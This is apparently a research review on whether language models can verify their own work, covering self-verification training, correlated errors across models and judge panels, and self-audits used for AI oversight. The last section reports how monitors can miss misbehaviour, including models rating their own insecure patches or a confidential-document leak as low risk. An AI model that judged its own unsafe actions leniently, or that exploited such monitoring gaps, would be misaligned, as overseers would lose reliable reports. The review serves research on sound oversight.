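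In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen2.5 models to check their own answers to mathematics problems. Each model answered every problem eight times, and a program labelled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer. The model then judged a selection of its own answers, half of them right and half wrong, and earned a reward when its verdict matched the label. Because of the even split, a model couldn't earn a high reward by accepting everything.

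The table shows how accurately the models judged solutions written by another model.

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | After training to solve | After training to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training models to solve problems barely improved the smallest model's judgement and made the middle-sized model's judgement worse. Chen and colleagues conclude that getting better at solving problems doesn't make a model better at verification. The largest model is a partial exception, because training it to solve problems improved its verdicts almost as much as training it to verify did.

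Training the models to verify also made them better at solving problems, by about as much as ordinary training did. After this training, the largest model needed a quarter as much text per problem. Chen and colleagues also tested combining the smallest model's verdicts on its own answers with a majority vote. Before training, adding the verdicts lowered accuracy on one of four benchmarks by 3.6 points and barely changed the others. After training, adding them raised accuracy on three benchmarks by 1.2 to 3.4 points and left the fourth unchanged. The 3.4-point gain amounts to one more correct answer, because that benchmark has only 30 problems.

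An earlier method, SCoRe, trained models to revise their answers. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) first showed why the training was needed. When a Gemini model tried competition mathematics problems a second time, its accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%, because it corrected 4.6% of all answers but changed 15.8% from right to wrong.

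Training the model on examples of successful corrections helped little. Some of the resulting models left their answers almost unchanged. Others learned to fix the mistakes in the training examples but not the different mistakes they made after training. SCoRe therefore trains the model on its own current attempts. It begins by improving the second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's. It then trains both attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one.

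An automatic checker scores the attempts during training, but the model doesn't have access to it afterwards. Kumar and colleagues report that this training improved self-correction on these mathematics problems by 15.6 points. The model's score fell by 11.2 points on its second attempt before training and rose by 4.4 after it, so most of the improvement came from eliminating that loss.

### Training on proofs

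A program can check a final answer by comparing it with a reference, but it can't check a proof written in ordinary language this way. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first had mathematicians score each proof in a set 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if it had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. They then trained a verifier to write a critique of a proof and predict its score.

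A verifier could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the correct score of 0, even if it invented the fault it reported. The mathematicians therefore also scored critiques, and Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported faults were real. After they added the meta-verifier's scores to the reward, the average quality of the critiques, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted proof scores as accurately as before.

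The generator needed its own training in self-assessment. When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues changed its reward to:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessed score × quality of the critique)

If the critique is sound, a complete proof that the model rates as complete earns 1. A fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the model admits the flaw and 0 if it claims the proof is complete. The model therefore earns something for admitting a flaw, but more for finding and fixing it.

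The final model wrote and checked proofs without any other model. For the hardest problems, it started with 64 proofs, checked each 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Human experts judged that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition. Its complete solutions had passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems it usually identified the real faults in its proofs. Proofs that passed the five checks in the Gemini system described earlier were much less reliable.

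### Training a model to decline to answer

Factual questions are a harder test of training because they offer little to work out. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) present VeriFY, which trains a model to question its own answer and to decline if the answer doesn't hold up. They build each training example in five steps:

1. The model answers a trivia question.
2. A larger model writes a related question that tests the answer, for example by rephrasing the original.
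3. The model answers the related question without seeing its first answer.
4. The model answers the original question again, this time with the related question and its answer in view.
5. The larger model decides whether the two answers to the original question agree. If they do, the example ends with the answer, and otherwise it ends with a refusal.

The examples contain false answers, which a model could learn through ordinary training. VeriFY therefore leaves the false answers in the text but doesn't train the model to produce them. To identify them, Altinisik and colleagues check answers to the original question against reference answers and have two larger models judge answers to the related question.

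Before training, Gemma-2-9B answered 77% of the test questions correctly and 22% incorrectly. With one version of VeriFY, it answered 75% correctly and 10% incorrectly, and declined the rest. Declining whenever repeated samples disagreed worked almost as well for this model (74% correct and 11% incorrect). This method required no training but used more computation per question. The two methods differed more for Llama-3.1-8B. With repeated samples, it declined more often, answering only 58% correctly and 2% incorrectly, compared with 76% and 10% after training with VeriFY.

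### Where the skill comes from

All of these models can check or revise their answers alone once training is over, but none of them learned to do so alone.

| Method | Skill | Source of the training labels |
|---|---|---|
| SCoRe | Revising answers in mathematics and programming | An automatic answer checker |
| Chen and colleagues | Judging answers in mathematics | A program with reference answers |
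| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Judging and revising proofs | Mathematicians, later replaced by trained verifiers |
| VeriFY | Declining doubtful factual questions | Reference answers and larger models |

The trained models learned to tell right answers from wrong ones using outside information, so their success isn't evidence that self-checking works without such training. The same papers suggest that it often doesn't. Before training, the Gemini model lost accuracy by revising its answers, the smallest Qwen model misjudged more than half of the solutions it saw, and DeepSeek's generator tended to approve its own flawed proofs.

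In *Mind the Gap*, the labels came from the models themselves. Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 models rate their own answers to school mathematics problems, trained each model on the answers it had approved, and repeated the process. Accuracy improved at first, but after two or three rounds the self-check added almost nothing. The answers also became less varied, and a large batch of samples was less likely than before to contain a correct one. Song and colleagues suggest that the models settled on wrong answers to some questions because they couldn't recognise rare correct ones.

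### Questions without labels

Labels are scarcest for the questions where self-checks would be most useful, but there is good evidence that a trained skill carries over to new, similar questions. After training only on trivia, Gemma-2-9B became more reliable on three other sets of factual questions. With another version of VeriFY, the share of the model's answers that were right rose from 44% to 56% on HotpotQA, from 54% to 64% on questions people had typed into Google, and from 50% to 58% on FreshQA, which includes recent events. But the model also declined to answer 12–19% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

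Kumar and colleagues used SCoRe to train a model on one set of programming problems and found a 9.1-point improvement in self-correction on another. The DeepSeek results are the strongest evidence of this kind, because the model had no reference solutions to the competition problems and experts graded its proofs afterwards.

Evidence for wider transfer is weaker. Chen and colleagues leave open whether their results hold outside mathematics. Sun and colleagues also tested process reward models, which are trained specifically to judge each step of a solution. They failed on the spoiled solutions in much the same way as the general models, so training on labelled steps had not taught them to judge reasoning separately from the answer.

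VeriFY also transferred poorly between model families. When Altinisik and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on examples generated by a Qwen model, the model declined to answer only 1.5% of questions, and 80% of its answers were right, barely more than the 78% before training. They suspect that different families represent uncertainty differently. A simpler explanation is that the examples showed which facts the Qwen model didn't know, and Gemma has different gaps.

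Both 2026 training methods also leave out errors that a self-check is especially likely to miss. Chen and colleagues discard a problem if all eight of the model's answers are wrong. Altinisik and colleagues discard an example if the first answer is wrong and the second agrees with it. They do this because such examples provide little signal or would teach the model to trust a false answer. But the models then get little direct practice at rejecting errors they make every time, even though the labels could identify many of them.

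DeepSeek's automatic labelling has a related weakness. In the last two rounds of training, a proof counted as complete if repeated critiques found no fault that the system could confirm. If every critique misses the same fault, the flawed proof enters the training data labelled correct. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, but neither the labels nor the trained model's verdicts can be tested this way on problems that nobody can yet grade.

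## Checking with another model or with outside evidence

A developer without labels can still check an answer using something the generator lacks, such as a second model with different weights or outside evidence. Lu and colleagues measured larger gains when the verifier came from a different model family than the generator. A second model can add less if it often makes the same mistakes as the first.

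### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models pick the same wrong option when both get a question wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, the average pair did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

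Suppose a system accepts a model's answer only if a second model gives the same one, and the second model also fails on half of the questions the first got wrong. If both models chose at random among three wrong options on those questions, about 17% of the first model's errors would get through. If their wrong answers matched at the Helm rate, 30% would get through.

Kim and colleagues then used a regression to see which pairs of models agree most often on wrong answers. The table shows the change in percentage points, and the last row is the sum of their separate estimates for the two models' accuracy.

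| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | – |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

On HELM, choosing a verifier from another developer helps, but the benefit is much smaller than the harm from pairing two strong models. An older Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although nobody has publicly reported a link between them.

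More accurate models may share more errors partly because of the test itself. Strong models get the easy questions right, and the questions they still miss may have one especially tempting wrong option. A mistake in the answer key would also make accurate models seem to share an error, because they would all give the correct answer and be marked wrong.

Shared errors also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others, the key inflated the scores of models less accurate than that model, especially those from the same developer. It lowered the scores of more accurate models, since it counted their correct answers as wrong wherever it contained a mistake.

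### Nine judges worth about two

Larger panels have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The main task was natural language inference, with 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it must choose which of two hypotheses better explains some observations. Each question had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as the right answer.

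For each pair of judges, Kohli computed the correlation between their errors across the questions. On MNLI, the average over all 36 pairs was 0.391. The formula for the effective number of votes then gives

effective votes = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 ÷ 4.13 = 2.18

Five judges would be worth 1.96 votes on average, and four more would add only 0.22. With the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6 votes.

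Kohli also simulated judges that had the same individual error patterns but voted independently, to see how much the shared errors reduced accuracy. The table includes a fourth test, RewardBench, in which judges choose the better of two responses.

| Test | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Panel accuracy if votes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
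| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best judge matched or beat the panel every time, but a developer needs labelled questions to identify it. Without labels, a developer who picked a judge at random would get 67.5% accuracy on MNLI on average, about 4.5 points below the panel's vote.

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI questions and were wrong on 29 of them (9%). Independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong. A user who sees only the verdicts can't tell a unanimously wrong panel from a unanimously right one, as Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*.

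Kohli found no easy way to make the judges more independent. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature left the number of effective votes almost unchanged. Asking the judges to reason first lowered it to 1.94. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or by error rates estimated from the votes themselves, recovered at most 11% of the shortfall. The three most correlated pairs all came from different companies, with Claude and Gemini highest at 0.60. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better figure of 3.51 effective votes for ten open-weight judges, but also finds that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed don't remove the shared errors.

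### Are the shared errors real?

Kohli counts any disagreement with the human majority as an error, and on an ambiguous question that majority can be narrow. If 49 people choose "neutral" and 47 choose "contradiction", the answers of nine models that choose "contradiction" count as nine shared errors, though the models may only have read the sentences in the same defensible way. Of the 51 MNLI questions that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of the dataset where people disagreed most. On average, 35% of the annotators had chosen the panel's wrong answer.

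Kohli tried to separate ambiguity from shared error in several ways. Randomly shuffling each judge's errors among questions with similar levels of human disagreement lowered the average correlation from 0.391 to 0.06, and none of the 10,000 shuffles came near the original value. Human disagreement explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall on MNLI when the questions were sorted into three levels of disagreement, and 13.5% with ten levels.

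These controls account for how much people disagreed, but not for models that resolve the same ambiguity in the same way. The 179 questions on which at least 80% of people agreed provide a better test. On these questions, the judges were worth 2.67 independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.30 instead of 0.39. The correlation was higher (0.44) on RewardBench, which has fixed answers instead of a human vote. Ambiguity therefore seems to exaggerate the shared error on MNLI, but most of the correlation remains without it.

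Kohli also estimates that panels of ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. That comparison favours people, because the same annotators' votes define the right answer.

Rough numerical estimates avoid the problem of a human majority, though an answer key can still be wrong. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), an audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possible mistakes, and removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. Errors correlated at 0.906 between two estimates from the same model and at 0.591 between estimates from different models. By the effective-votes formula, two estimates from one model are worth 1.05 independent ones and two from different models are worth 1.26, so a second model adds some independence but much less than a whole extra vote.

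### When a second model still helps

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions written and reviewed by people with legal training. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure may include questions that only one model missed, where agreement is automatic, so it isn't directly comparable with the 60% on Helm. A vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5% alone.

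The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored almost ten points above their average, so it would help a developer who doesn't know which model is best, although Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but with four options per question, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% figure therefore doesn't support their claim that the models collectively know the answers. Flaws in the benchmark also caused some of the shared failures. Two of the ten hardest questions referred to a document missing from the prompt, and another had an option that contradicted itself, "thirty percent (10%)".

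The models' answers clustered by ability more than by company, and Claude Opus 4.5 grouped with Gemini rather than with Claude Sonnet. Shared right answers would produce some of this clustering even if the models' errors were unrelated. Still, the clustering fits Ding's finding that Claude and GPT models often chose the same wrong option.

A vote among different models can also do better than a vote among one model's samples. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement across models beat self-consistency on five reasoning benchmarks. With 12 candidate answers, the advantage on AIME 2024 was 20 percentage points, or six problems if the test had its usual 30. These gains are compatible with the poor results of Kohli's panel, because that panel was compared with its best member rather than with repeated samples from a single model.

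Two models reviewing the same document or code can find different faults. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by another model found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from the difference between the models. A review by the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash was no better than one by Opus. Because Song planted the errors, the experiment can't show how well another model catches mistakes that the generator makes itself and accepts as correct.

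### Choosing models that fail differently

If company names are a poor guide to shared errors, a developer needs another way to choose a second model. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict which models fail together from their answers to open-ended prompts, where no answer key is needed. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 prompts, then measured how well a file-compression program could shorten pairs of responses. If C(x) is the compressed length of response x, and C(xy) is the compressed length of x and y joined together, then:

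distance = [C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)] ÷ the larger of C(x) and C(y)

Suppose two responses compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately, and to 180 bytes when joined. The distance is (180 − 100) ÷ 120, or 0.67. If they shared more patterns, the joined text would compress to fewer bytes and the distance would be smaller. Tieman and Markou then repeated the measurement on scrambled text to remove the part of the distance that comes only from how often each character appears.

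They compared the remaining distance with how often two models gave the same wrong answer on ten benchmarks, after correcting for chance. More distant pairs shared fewer failures on all ten, with an average rank correlation of −0.216 after adjusting for accuracy and differences in meaning. Differences in meaning alone had almost no correlation with shared failures (−0.019). The corrected rate of shared failure fell by about half, from 0.167 in the most similar group of pairs to 0.086 in the most different.

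This could help a developer narrow the candidates, but a correlation of −0.2 leaves most of the variation unexplained, and even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance would predict. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing distant models makes a panel more accurate.

### What outside evidence changes

Two models trained on similar text may have learned the same false claim. A calculation, a source document, a program run or a formal proof checker gives a result that doesn't depend on that claim. These checks can also fail, since a database can be out of date or a test can miss a rare case, but they won't necessarily fail on the same questions as the model.

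In the earlier example of a blind spot, unlimited self-checks left 700 right answers and 60 wrong ones, a reliability of 92.1%. If an outside test passes every right answer and catches half of all errors, whether or not self-checks can detect them, 30 wrong answers remain and reliability rises to 95.9%.

*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) compared the two kinds of check on 3,241 computer programs. Seven models read each program and voted on whether it was correct, and the majority vote was right 82.4% of the time. Running about a fifth of the available tests on each program gave the right verdict 87.6% of the time.

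In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a program to count the n-digit numbers that start or end with 1. For n greater than 1, it used the formula 18 × 10^(n−2), which is correct. For two digits, the formula gives 18, which counts the ten numbers from 10 to 19 and the eight others that end in 1. The program passed the tests, but the panel rejected it by four votes to three, and one judge supported its verdict with a mistaken derivation.

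Shu also replaced one majority-side judge's vote with the test result, but this raised the panel's accuracy only to 85.6%. Changing one of seven votes can reverse the majority only when the split is four to three, which was the case for 16% of the programs. Counting the test as one vote among seven therefore wasted much of its value, and the developer would have done better to use the test alone.

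Unlike many real tests, these tests could miss a bug but never reject a correct program, because they came from the same collection that defined whether a program was correct. Even so, on the main set of problems, the test's errors correlated with the judges' errors (0.31) about as strongly as the judges' errors did with each other (0.28). On a second, harder set, the correlation between test and judges was close to zero. A bug that appears only in unusual cases can escape both a reader and a short test, so evidence from outside a model can still miss some of the same errors the model misses.

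### The same model with files and tools

A model can check its own answers against outside evidence without a second model. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) used one model as both generator and verifier but let the verifier open and search files and run code. The tasks were long office jobs, such as writing a report or completing a spreadsheet from a folder of documents. For each task, the verifier received ten of the model's finished attempts.

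Agreement among the attempts was a poor guide to correctness. On one set of professional tasks, when all ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same value, that value was wrong 34% of the time. When the attempts disagreed, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most common value was right only 47% of the time.

VeriHarness therefore runs two investigations in separate conversations. One looks for evidence that settles disagreements, and the other tries to disprove claims that every attempt shares. The paper's example is a request for a company's 2025 revenue from its final financial report. Two attempts give 100 million dollars, a figure from a draft, and a third gives 120 million dollars. The first investigation checks the version history and finds that the final report supports 120 million. The second checks the currency, which is the same in all three attempts, and finds that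 it should be euros. A third conversation combines the findings, chooses the best attempt and corrects it.

The table gives average scores on five sets of tasks.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote over ten attempts | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Choosing an attempt, with tools but no further guidance | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| Choosing an attempt with VeriHarness | 51.6 | 53.7 |
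| Choosing and correcting an attempt with VeriHarness | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Best of the ten attempts, chosen by the grader | 62.7 | 63.1 |

The full method gained 6.2 points with Gemini and 6.4 with Claude over a single attempt. Tools alone brought about half of the improvement from choosing among attempts. The rest came from the separate investigations and from 18 written guides, most of which cover how the verifier should read a type of file, which source has authority, or which errors to look for. Choosing helped mainly where attempts disagreed. On the professional tasks, it gained 6.1 points when Claude's attempts differed and 0.6 when they all gave the same answer, because there was no better answer to choose.

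### Checking equations as the model writes them

Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, went further by not letting the model choose what to check. Their program scans a solution while the model writes it and picks out equations by fixed rules. It then substitutes numbers for the variables and compares the two sides. If they differ, the program deletes everything the model wrote after the faulty step and adds a sentence that gives both values and restarts the step. The model continues from there.

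They tested three open models on 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, with five attempts per problem.

| Model | Accuracy without the check | Accuracy with the check | Answers interrupted at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 22% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 42% |

Each check took about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and the models wrote only 6–7% more text. The added sentence begins with "Wait", the word that made models much better at correcting their own text in Tsui's experiments. Elimelech and colleagues compared their method only with uninterrupted writing, so part of the gain could come from that word rather than the calculation.

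The program found a faulty equation in only 22% to 72% of the wrong answers, depending on the model. It can't detect a misread problem, a false premise followed by correct algebra, or a mistake written in words. It also interrupted many good solutions. More than half of Qwen3-30B's answers contained a flagged equation, but only 38% of its answers were wrong, so the program must have flagged at least about a quarter of the right answers. Some of these flags may have caught slips that the model later corrected, and others were probably false alarms about equations that hold only under the problem's assumptions.

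Finding an error also didn't guarantee a correction. When the models solved the problems again with the check running, they corrected 21% to 51% of the wrong answers that had a flagged equation. Some of those would have been corrected on any new attempt, because the models' answers vary. A fairer measure is the accuracy of all flagged answers, which rose by 6 to 10 percentage points.

### What still depends on the model

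Outside evidence can test only the claims that someone chooses to check, and in most systems the model chooses them. In about 70% of the cases where VeriHarness missed an error that all ten attempts shared, the verifier confirmed a correct intermediate result, but the error was in a later step.

Better instructions can reduce this problem. Zhang and colleagues started with no guides and had Claude write and revise them after seeing how a grader had marked its failures. This raised scores on new tasks by 11.0 points for professional tasks and 5.7 for spreadsheets. One of the learned rules was not to accept a shared value just because a recalculation gives the same result. The improvement again came from outside labels, since the grader's marks showed which confirmed values were wrong.

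The model must also turn the claim into a test, and it can repeat its original mistake in doing so. Suppose a user asks for a company's revenue in its financial year, which ends in June, and the model adds up the months from January to December. If it then writes a program to check the total, the program will probably add up the same months and confirm the wrong figure. The program independently checks the arithmetic but not the choice of months. The database check in chemistry had a similar problem when it compared correct experimental values with calculated ones.

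A formal proof checker has the same limit. It can establish that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the formal statement matches what the user asked. If the model adds an assumption that makes the theorem easier to prove, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. A person who understands the formal language can often catch this by reading the statement alone, which is usually much shorter than the proof.

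## What follows for AI oversight that relies on self-audits

AI agents now produce far more code, actions and reports than people can review, so developers use language models to check them. The checking model is often the same model that did the work, or a closely related one. Such a self-audit has the weaknesses of the self-checks described so far, but its false acceptances can do more harm by letting an unsafe action go ahead or rewarding bad behaviour in training.

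### Where models oversee models

OpenAI uses one of its own models to monitor the coding agents that its staff use, according to AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks*. IT Brief UK reports that the monitor covered tens of millions of coding sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by deliberate tests. It also flagged every case that employees had reported separately. Employees can report only what they notice, so this match is encouraging but reveals little about incidents that both they and the monitor missed. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for outside developers, warns that monitoring can miss problems and tells them to keep human approval for consequential actions.

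OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes training a model to follow its answer with a separate statement of what it did wrong.

The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that model judges supply rewards and filter synthetic data during training. A judge's false acceptances matter more in training than in a single check, because the model being trained earns a reward for every error the judge misses.

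Safety evaluations also rely on automated checks. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Half as many flags means half as many incidents only if the automated check catches the same share of both models' incidents. If it caught 80% of Sol's and 40% of Astra's, the number of flags would halve even if both models misbehaved equally often.

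### The same action in a new conversation

A monitor can read an agent's action in a new conversation, or the developer can simply ask the agent about it in a follow-up question. The follow-up is easier to build and cheaper to run, because the model has already processed the conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether the choice affects the verdict. They gave ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the same kinds of action to rate in three formats:

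1. The action appears in a user's message at the start of a new conversation.
2. The action appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
3. The model produces the action and rates it within a single reply.

One experiment used SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues. The models wrote patches (proposed code changes) for issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, then rated how likely the patches were to be correct. The software's own tests determined which patches worked.

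Khullar and colleagues used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated passing patches from failing ones. The AUROC is the chance that a random passing patch gets a higher rating than a random failing one, with ties counting as half.

When models rated their own patches in a new conversation, the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared as the model's earlier reply, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in one reply. This means the chance of a failing patch being rated above a passing one rose from about 1% to 8% and 11%. Most of the change came from failing patches, whose ratings rose more than those of passing ones. Overrating failing patches is a worse error for a monitor than underrating passing ones, because a monitor is meant to stop failing patches.

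The researchers also led models to write insecure code and kept only the cases in which a model did so. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own work. In another test, Claude Opus 4 sometimes leaked confidential documents and then rated the leak 0 out of 10 for risk when asked in the same conversation, but 9 or 10 when asked in a new one. Large shifts towards a harsher rating were five to ten times rarer.

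Every model showed the effect on at least one task, but not on every task. Telling the model who had written the code made little difference. In a new conversation, average ratings typically stayed within half a point out of 10 whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model itself, attributed it to another model or named no author. Khullar and colleagues also varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating and found no consistent change in the bias.

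Moving the action into a new conversation is therefore an easy remedy for this form of leniency. On SWE-bench, that was enough for models to judge their own patches almost perfectly, far better than in most of the self-checks above. It won't always be enough, because the models in VeriMap judged every answer in a new conversation and still accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors.

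The experiments were also short and simple. Khullar and colleagues did not test sessions with many turns, and they had only a few cases of a model doing something seriously wrong without being led to it.

### Why tests on other models' outputs look too good

Developers often test a monitor on a fixed collection of labelled actions because they can reuse it for every new version. Khullar and colleagues show that this can mislead them. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches written by GPT-5 but presented as its own earlier work, the AUROC was 0.99 in both the formats that had done badly before. The problem appeared only when a model rated patches it had written itself, so a developer who tested the follow-up format on the fixed collection would have missed it.

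This error also makes the threshold too low for the monitor's own patches. Suppose bad patches in the collection get an average rating of 3 and nearly all are rated below 5, so a developer blocks every patch rated below 5. If the monitor rates its own bad patches two points higher, their average is 5, and about half of them pass.

Khullar's comparison holds the format constant and changes the author, but a borrowed collection may still leave out the mistakes that the monitored model makes most often. VeriMap found that the odds of acceptance were at least twice as high for a model's own errors.

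### Judges that resemble the models they judge

Using a different model as judge means that no model checks its own work, but the two models may still make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, argue that shared mistakes become a bigger problem as models improve. They base this on three findings: judges favour models that resemble them, training one model on another's labels works better when the two differ, and more capable models resemble each other more.

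They measure resemblance with a score called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models would give the same answer if each had its actual accuracy but the errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. Take two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. By chance they would both be right on 64% of questions and choose the same wrong option on 1.3%, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they really agree on 79%, CAPA is (0.79 − 0.653) ÷ 0.347, or about 0.39. (The full version uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option instead of only their top choices.)

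Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, getting 51% right against 41% for Qwen2.5-7B. Across models, a judge's marks correlated strongly with CAPA, the measure of similarity between models (0.84 on average). Part of this correlation is legitimate, because better models get higher marks and also tend to resemble good judges. Adjusting for accuracy still left a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

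Goel and colleagues compare this to recruiters who prefer candidates like themselves. A simpler explanation would also fit. Even a judge with no such preference has to rely on its own knowledge when it has no answer key, so it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given that answer itself.

The training experiments paired a small "supervisor" model with a larger "student" that learned from the supervisor's labels. The student improved more on tasks where the two had made different errors, though the link was modest after Goel and colleagues adjusted for the gap in accuracy (a correlation of −0.35 between similarity and improvement). The trained student correctly answered 42% of the test questions that the supervisor got right but the student got wrong when trained on true labels instead. So the supervisor passed on some knowledge that the student lacked. A model that labels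 its own training data can't add knowledge this way, although it may still learn to use the knowledge it has more reliably.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that CAPA, a measure of how similar models' errors are, rose with accuracy. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern on larger leaderboards. The difficulty of the questions that capable models get wrong seems to explain only a little of it. If the trend continues, people will depend on model judges most when those judges share the most errors with the models they judge.

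The evidence is correlational, comes mostly from multiple-choice questions, and covers only models from 2025 or earlier. The argument is also weaker when the judge can run the code or open the source document, because it then depends less on its own beliefs.

### How many labels a judge can save

A self-audit often produces a single figure, such as the share of answers or actions that the judge accepted. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains why this share is not the model's accuracy: it includes wrong answers that the judge accepts and leaves out right ones that it rejects. The judge in the first worked example accepted 95% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. It would accept 87.5% of the answers from a model that is right 70% of the time, and 92.5% from a model that is right 90% of the time. The audit figure differs by only five points, although the second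 model makes a third as many errors.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that, for yes/no questions, a judge can rank models in reverse order of accuracy. Suppose the judge's own answers to 100 questions serve as the key, and 80 of them are right. Model A gets those 80 right and 5 more, and makes the judge's mistake on the other 15, so it scores 95 with 85 correct answers. Model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more, and makes the judge's mistake on the other 5, so it scores 85 with 95 correct answers. A model loses a point each time it is right and the judge is wrong. Real models don't fit this pattern exactly, but when the judge is older than the models it grades, the results come closer to it as those models improve.

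A developer can correct the figure with a small set of true labels. The standard method takes the share of cases that the judge accepts in a large unlabelled set, then adds the average difference between the true label and the verdict in the labelled set. This removes the bias, so the remaining question is how many labels it takes. Dorner and colleagues show that the judge can stretch n labels to the value of at most

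n ÷ (1 − correlation²)

where the correlation is between the judge's verdicts and the truth. More verdicts don't raise this limit. If the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the judged model's answers (and at least half the time), the squared correlation is at most one half. Even the best unbiased method then saves no more than half of the labels.

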